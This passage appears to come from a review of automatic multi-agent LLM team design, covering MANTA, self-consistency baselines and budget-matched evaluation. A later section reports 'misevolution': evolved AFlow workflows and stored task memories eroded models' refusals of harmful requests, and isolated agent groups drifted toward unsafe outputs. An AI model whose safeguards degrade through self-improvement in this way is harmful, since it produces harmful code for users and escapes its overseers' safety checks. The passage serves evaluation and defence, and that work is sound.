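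Two methods from October 2026 keep the topology fixed and tune other combinations. *From Agents to Edges* (2026) presents PACO, which rewrites the sender's instructions, the receiver's instructions and their shared convention together for each link. UniMASO tunes each agent's prompt and choice of backbone model together. In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) compared it with a team that ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for every agent and had prompts tuned by MASPO. UniMASO scored about the same (70.4 versus 69.8) and cut the cost of running the team by 85%.

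### MANTA: revising the team during a task

MASS and TCP-MCP finish redesigning the team before it starts work. MANTA plans a team for each task and can revise that team during the task.

In MANTA, the planner, a language model, reads the task and the playbook of past lessons, then chooses a pattern, the roles and up to five agents. Ordinary program code checks that the design is valid and runs the team for one turn. The auditor then reads the record for signs of trouble, such as a failed tool call or an answer that nobody checked. If it finds a serious problem, the planner can revise the design once, and the team gets a final turn. In one case, a worker had too many parts of a search to handle and its tool failed. MANTA gave that worker its own small subgroup and left the rest of the team unchanged.

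MANTA learns the playbook's lessons without seeing the right answers. It labels a run "procedurally clean" if the auditor raised no flags and the agents reached a firm consensus. The lessons could therefore favour teams that agree smoothly on wrong answers. The label is still somewhat informative, since runs that the auditor did not flag for repair were correct 83.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for flagged runs.

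Huang and colleagues tested MANTA on 30 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three runs of each. Every agent used Gemma 4 31B. BrowseComp requires long web searches, StableToolBench tests tool use, and PlanCraft tests planning. The table shows success rates, in percent, for some of the methods.

| Method | BrowseComp | StableToolBench | PlanCraft | WorkBench | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
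| One agent | 34.4 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 41.1 | 85.6 | 59.3 |
| Best fixed team (orchestrator with discussion) | 64.4 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 20.0 | 93.3 | 66.2 |
| MASS | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 46.7 | 95.6 | 62.5 |
| ADAS | 48.9 | 77.8 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 90.0 | 68.2 |
| MANTA | 76.7 | 82.2 | 76.7 | 43.3 | 91.1 | 74.0 |

MANTA has the best average, 5.8 points ahead of ADAS, but nearly all of that lead comes from BrowseComp. Without it, MANTA averages 73.3 and ADAS 73.1. On WorkBench, MANTA trails ADAS by 23 points and barely beats a single agent. With 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 points in a single run, so many of the smaller differences mean little, but the BrowseComp and WorkBench gaps are too large to dismiss this way.

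ADAS had an advantage in the comparison because it used scored tasks to search for a design, while MANTA had no scores to learn from. However, the token totals for ADAS and similar methods include their searches, which favours MANTA. Excluding its search, ADAS used about 28,000 tokens per task, compared with about 78,000 for MANTA.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of MANTA and reran it on 120 tasks from four of the benchmarks. Success fell from 71.7% to 57.5% with a fixed starting team and to 60.8% without repairs. They conclude that initial planning contributes most. Both parts help, but their effects differ by only four tasks, which is too few to rank them.

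Their test of larger repair budgets is weaker. They allowed zero to three revisions, reran only the failed tasks at each step and counted a task as solved if it succeeded on any attempt. Some tasks would succeed on a second attempt even if the repairs were useless.

### Lead models that create subagents

Some deployed products also let a model put together its own team. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a lead session can start other sessions as teammates, give them instructions and assign them tasks. Anthropic released this feature, called agent teams, as an experiment in February 2026. The lead chooses a temporary team to suit the job.

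Users can save a subagent, with its prompt and permitted tools, as a file that later sessions can call. But in the February release, the product did not compare teams by score and carry the better one forward. It redesigned the team for each task and left it to users to save parts for later, so it does not meet Fang and colleagues' definition of self-evolution.

### Whether prompts or topology matter more

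Fang and colleagues argue that good prompts cannot make up for a poor topology. Their paper is a survey, so the claim rests on other groups' systems and on the sound general argument that no wording can make an agent use information it never receives.

Zhou and colleagues put more weight on prompts and have experiments to support this. On MATH, tuning one agent's prompt raised accuracy more per token than adding agents with standard prompts. On HotpotQA, debate was the only block that improved on a tuned single agent, by 3 points. Their largest gain, the 6 points between the tuned single agent and the best tuned block, is harder to interpret because it comes from both better prompts and having several agents, and the experiment does not separate the two.

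Nair, Wu and colleagues (2026) do separate them in *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation*. Their system, SWORD, predicts how many people in a simulated population wear masks and how many stars a reviewer gives. They ran each of four kinds of search ten times with GPT-5.4-mini. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| What the search changed | Mask-wearing rate | Star rating |
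|---|---|---|
| Workflow only | 0.069 | 0.456 |
| Prompts only | 0.023 | 0.301 |
| Workflow, then prompts | 0.180 | 0.510 |
| Both together | 0.022 | 0.257 |

Changing the prompts alone produced most of the improvement. Searching prompts and workflow together was slightly better, although the difference on star ratings could be due to chance. The staged search did worse than changing the workflow alone, which is odd because it could have kept its first-stage team and stopped. Nair and colleagues attribute this to early commitment to a bad workflow. Part of the problem may be that the second stage had no safeguard against making the team worse.

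They also found that the best workflow often changed as the prompts improved. This fits the coupling argument but doesn't prove it, because SWORD also proposed new workflows in each round, and some of them may have replaced the previous best simply because they were better.

The MANTA experiments give the strongest evidence that topology matters. On BrowseComp, fixed teams with the same set of roles scored from 43% with simple voting to 64% with an orchestrator and discussion. On WorkBench the order reversed, with voting at 41% and the orchestrator at 20%. These differences of about 20 points are larger than any gain from the topology search in MASS.

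The two sides tested different kinds of work. MASS was tested mostly on self-contained questions, where one agent already has what it needs and better instructions help a lot. Success in web searches and office tasks depends more on which agent finds out what, and on whether two agents repeat the same action. Tuning the prompts first is a reasonable default on a limited budget, but for teams that use tools, a few different topologies are worth trying before much work goes into the wording.

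## Testing whether the new team is better and still safe

A redesigned team usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent. Extra calls can raise accuracy even if the agents never exchange a message, so the team's design may contribute nothing even when the team beats a single call. Safety needs a separate test because task scores do not measure it.

### Giving the single agent the same budget

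*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates the problem using results from a study of debate. Across 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single agent's answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote over the five agents' opening answers was right 74.7% of the time. The apparent gain from debate came from having five answers, and the discussion itself lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

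Five answers are still a smaller budget than a debate, because debaters also read each other's messages. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest messages. The same tokens would pay for

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

answers from a single agent, where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With three agents, two rounds and prompts as long as the answers ($r$ = 0.5), $k$ is 6 + 3 = 9. The fair opponent for this team of three is one agent with nine attempts.

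The budgets don't have to match exactly, but any mismatch should work against the conclusion. Someone who claims that a team helps should give the single agent at least as much computation as the team, while someone who claims that it doesn't help should give the single agent no more than the team.

Results on the planning benchmark PlanCraft suggest how much the token budget can matter. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and hand-built teams the same total budget. The single agents solved 57% of the tasks, while the four kinds of team solved between 17% and 35%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, MANTA beat a single agent on PlanCraft, but with a much larger token budget overall. The models and prompts also differed between the two studies, so the budget may explain only part of the reversal.

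### Automatic design against repeated sampling

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six automatic methods with self-consistency using five samples per question. Besides AFlow, MaAS and ADAS, the study tested DyLAN, which ranks agents and keeps the most useful; MAS-Zero, which tries several designs for each question and uses a verifier to choose an answer; and MAS-Orchestra, whose trained orchestrator picks from ready-made subagents. The backbone models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

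The table shows percent accuracy with GPT-5. GPQA-Diamond has hard science questions, SWE-Bench Lite has faults in real software, and BrowseComp-Plus has research questions about a fixed collection of documents. The costs include any search for a design.

| Method | GPQA-Diamond | SWE-Bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus | Cost on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 87.1 | 43.9 | 83.3 | $13 |
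| Self-consistency | 87.4 | 57.1 | 83.9 | $67 |
| DyLAN | 82.3 | 56.0 | 76.2 | $46 |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 | 45.5 | 71.6 | $1,370 |
| AFlow | 84.1 | 39.1 | 75.8 | $190 |
| MaAS | 87.0 | 32.7 | 81.6 | $126 |
| ADAS | 85.2 | 27.2 | 67.6 | $650 |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 | 41.8 | 77.9 | $87 |

No automatic method beat self-consistency on any of these three benchmarks. Jwalapuram and colleagues report that the automatic methods cost up to ten times as much, but a few entries are higher, such as MAS-Zero's twentyfold cost on BrowseComp-Plus.

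Some choices in the experiment favoured the single agent. Its scores are the best observed, while the teams' scores are mostly averages over three runs. The searches also had only 32 validation questions per benchmark, and ADAS ran for fewer rounds than usual with GPT-5. These choices could explain the narrow gaps, but probably not why AFlow, MaAS and ADAS trailed by 18 points or more on SWE-Bench Lite.

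The designs help explain the scores. Seven of 14 final AFlow workflows just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is an existing method called self-consistency. This outcome was likely because AFlow had only three operators in this experiment (answer directly, reason step by step, combine answers).

MaAS collapsed differently. On BrowseComp-Plus, 74.2% of the operators its controller activated were plain single calls. With a model as strong as GPT-5, nearly every sampled team succeeds, so the teams get equal credit for success and only the cost term in MaAS's weights separates them. Using a single call is sensible when it does as well as a team, but then the money spent on training the controller brought no benefit.

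### Where teams did help

Some results from the same experiments favor teams. On HLE-Maths, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 33.9% with self-consistency, 38.2% with MAS-Zero and 37.6% with MAS-Orchestra. MAS-Zero cost 11 times as much as self-consistency, but MAS-Orchestra only 27% more. DyLAN raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 26.2% to 32.1% in a single run. GPT-4o, which solved fewer than 5% of the problems, gained nothing from any method. On GPQA-Diamond, DyLAN beat self-consistency by about 4 points with both Gemini and GPT-OSS-120B.

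Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that suits a team. Each problem gives a month of share prices and the trades of two to six investors, with a question such as which investor could have reached a profit target first. In their hand-built team, one agent turns the question into a structured list. Ordinary Python code then starts separate agents for each investor, which find the relevant prices and do the calculations. The code then compares the results. GPT-5's accuracy was 57.0% with self-consistency and 96.5% with the hand-built team, which cost 16% more, while the best automatic method gained 6 points.

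The Python code does some of the work that the single agent had to do itself, so the gain may not come entirely from having several agents. Still, all the automatic methods missed a much better design. The hand-built team also needed a capable model, since it barely helped GPT-4o.

### Equal calls and a wider synthesis

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of a planner, an executor and a critic with an executor working alone. Both had about the same number of model calls for their searches, and only the prompts could change.

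On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, the single agent's success rate rose from 65.7% to 75.4% after evolution, and the evolved team reached 76.9%. The team alone solved nine tasks and the evolved single agent alone solved seven, so the 1.5-point difference could easily be chance. The team also made 79% more calls per task during evaluation, so the result is inconclusive under the budget rule above.

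With an equal number of calls, the team got only 64 practice runs during its search, compared with 132 for the single agent. When Dylan and colleagues matched practice runs instead, the two tied at 73.9%. All of these results come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and one fixed topology.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's synthesis from November 2026 covers nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer from one agent, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several sampled answers instead. Most of those 53 advantages were already within the range expected by chance. The synthesis includes the studies by Jwalapuram and Kim, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. Six of the nine studies set out to audit teams sceptically, so the numbers don't show how often such advantages would disappear across the whole field.

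Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also says communication can help when the agents hold different information, when an outside check such as a test suite rejects bad changes, or when the agents run on different models that make different mistakes. The bug-repair team has a test suite to check its changes, but a fair comparison would let the single agent run the tests too.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, released in 2025. Results with newer models are mixed. With DeepSeek-V3.2, self-consistency slightly outscored Xuan and colleagues' evolved team on MMLU. With Gemma 4 31B, MANTA beat a single agent, though on its larger token budget. Neither DeepSeek-V3.2 nor Gemma 4 31B is among the strongest models of late 2026.

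It is hard to predict how stronger models will change these comparisons. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that teams will stop being useful on today's benchmarks as models improve. But the threshold doesn't always hold, since the share-price team started from 57% and still gained almost 40 points. Stronger models may also make teams worthwhile on problems that are currently too hard for them, as happened on HLE-Maths.

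### How practice on harmless tasks weakened refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. To look for it in team design, they ran AFlow for 20 rounds on ordinary programming exercises from HumanEval, with Qwen2.5-72B as the backbone model. They then gave requests for harmful code to the original one-step workflow and the final one. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and harmful completions rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although the model's parameters had not changed.

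The final workflow looked innocuous. It generated three answers independently, and an ensemble step picked one. This step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which is reasonable for a programming exercise but, for a harmful request, means choosing a working program over a refusal or a harmless imitation.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of the three answers has an independent 0.363 probability of being a refusal, and the ensemble step returns a refusal only when all three are refusals. The team would then refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the requests, close to the measured 5.6%. Real refusals are not independent, because the same requests tend to trigger them, so the evolved prompts may also have contributed. Half of the AFlow workflows that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined had much the same design, so the problem may be common.

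Shao and colleagues gave the ensemble step an extra instruction to pay attention to safety, but refusals rose only to 13.1% and harmful completions fell only to 77.5%.

The AFlow experiment covers one model and one domain, and the model refused few harmful requests to begin with. However, the same paper reports a larger drop in a single coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first but only 54.4% after three rounds of storing lessons from ordinary software repairs.

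Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that memories of harmless tasks increased harmful behaviour in all seven models they tested. On harmful web tasks, the rate of harmful completions rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When extra system instructions of the same length replaced the memories, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the content of the memories caused the increase rather than the longer prompt. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. The study tested single agents, but a team that carries lessons from task to task, as MANTA does in its playbook, could have the same problem.

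### Errors that spread between agents

AFlow's ensemble step shows that a team can be less safe than the answers it chooses from. Links between agents also create risks that no single agent has. Kim and colleagues studied these risks in 260 configurations, comparing single agents with four kinds of hand-built team. Teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and a final step only joined their outputs, and by a factor of 4.4 when a central orchestrator checked the agents' work.

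The factors of 17 and 4 estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on records of the agents' runs. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, and the larger factors did not significantly predict performance. The ranking still supports having an agent check the others' work at some point in the topology.

More links can also cause new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Kim and colleagues measured a rate of 1.8% for these errors in teams with an orchestrator, 3.2% in teams whose members talked directly to each other, and 12.4% in teams with both arrangements. An optimiser that adds a link to solve one problem may therefore create another. The researchers did not measure harmful behaviour, but an unsafe instruction could travel along the same links, and testing each agent alone would miss it.

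### Groups that learn only from each other

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that a group of agents cannot continuously evolve itself, stay completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged all at the same time. In the paper's full title, "anthropic safety" means safety for humans, not the company Anthropic.

They represent human safety standards as an ideal distribution over possible outputs, $\pi^*$, and the state of the whole group in round $t$ as $\Theta_t$. In each round, the agents generate a batch of outputs and then retrain on it. Isolation means that the safety standard can influence the next state, $\Theta_{t+1}$, only through the current one. Once $\Theta_t$ is known, also knowing the standard would not help to predict $\Theta_{t+1}$.

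A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t)$$

where $I$ measures how much information the group's state carries about the safety standard. This information can shrink from round to round, but it cannot grow.

The inequality also allows the information to stay the same, so Wang and colleagues need a reason for it to shrink, and they point to rare behaviour. If a safe behaviour appears with probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from a batch of $N$ outputs is $(1-p)^N$. A type of warning that appears in one output in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being missing from a batch of 1,000. They assume that behaviour missing from the training batch, and anything similar, tends to fade. Under that assumption, a decline in safety is likely, which is a weaker conclusion than the impossibility claimed in the abstract.

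Wang and colleagues also ran two isolated systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. In the system that retrained its models, the average harmfulness of responses to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The other system, which stored summaries of the agents' conversations, lost resistance to these prompts more slowly, but its truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues did not compare either system with one that received outside correction, so the experiment does not show that isolation caused the decline.

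The argument applies only partly to a system like AFlow. AFlow's models stay frozen, so they don't lose safe behaviour through retraining, and going back to the old workflow restores the old refusal rate. AFlow also gets outside feedback, because benchmark tests score every workflow, but those tests contain no information about how to handle harmful requests. A team with web access and thousands of test results can therefore still be isolated from the feedback that would keep it safe.

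Wang and colleagues propose remedies such as using an outside verifier to filter what the agents learn from, regularly comparing the agents with the original model, and returning to the last safe version if the group drifts too far. They did not test these remedies, but using them would be one way to follow Fang and colleagues' Endure law.

### A checking procedure

These results suggest five checks before a redesigned team replaces the old one:

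1. Test the team on tasks that the search never used. With 32 validation questions, as in Jwalapuram and colleagues' searches, one question is worth 3 points, so the winning design may simply have been lucky.
2. Compare the team with a single agent that has the same tools and at least the same budget. This is the comparison that erased 53 of the 123 apparent wins in the PACE synthesis. Report the cost of the search as well.
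3. Repeat both the search and the final test. In the equal-cost study, the team's lead came down to nine tasks against seven.
4. Remove or replace each part and see whether the score falls. When Jwalapuram and colleagues replaced DyLAN's specialists with generic assistants, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.4% to 54.4%, so the specialist roles added nothing.
5. Repeat the safety tests on the whole team after every accepted change, and restore the previous version if it fails. Include harmless requests, because Zhao and colleagues found that a fix for harmful behaviour can cause needless refusals. Such a test would have caught AFlow's drop in refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%, which its coding scores could not reveal.
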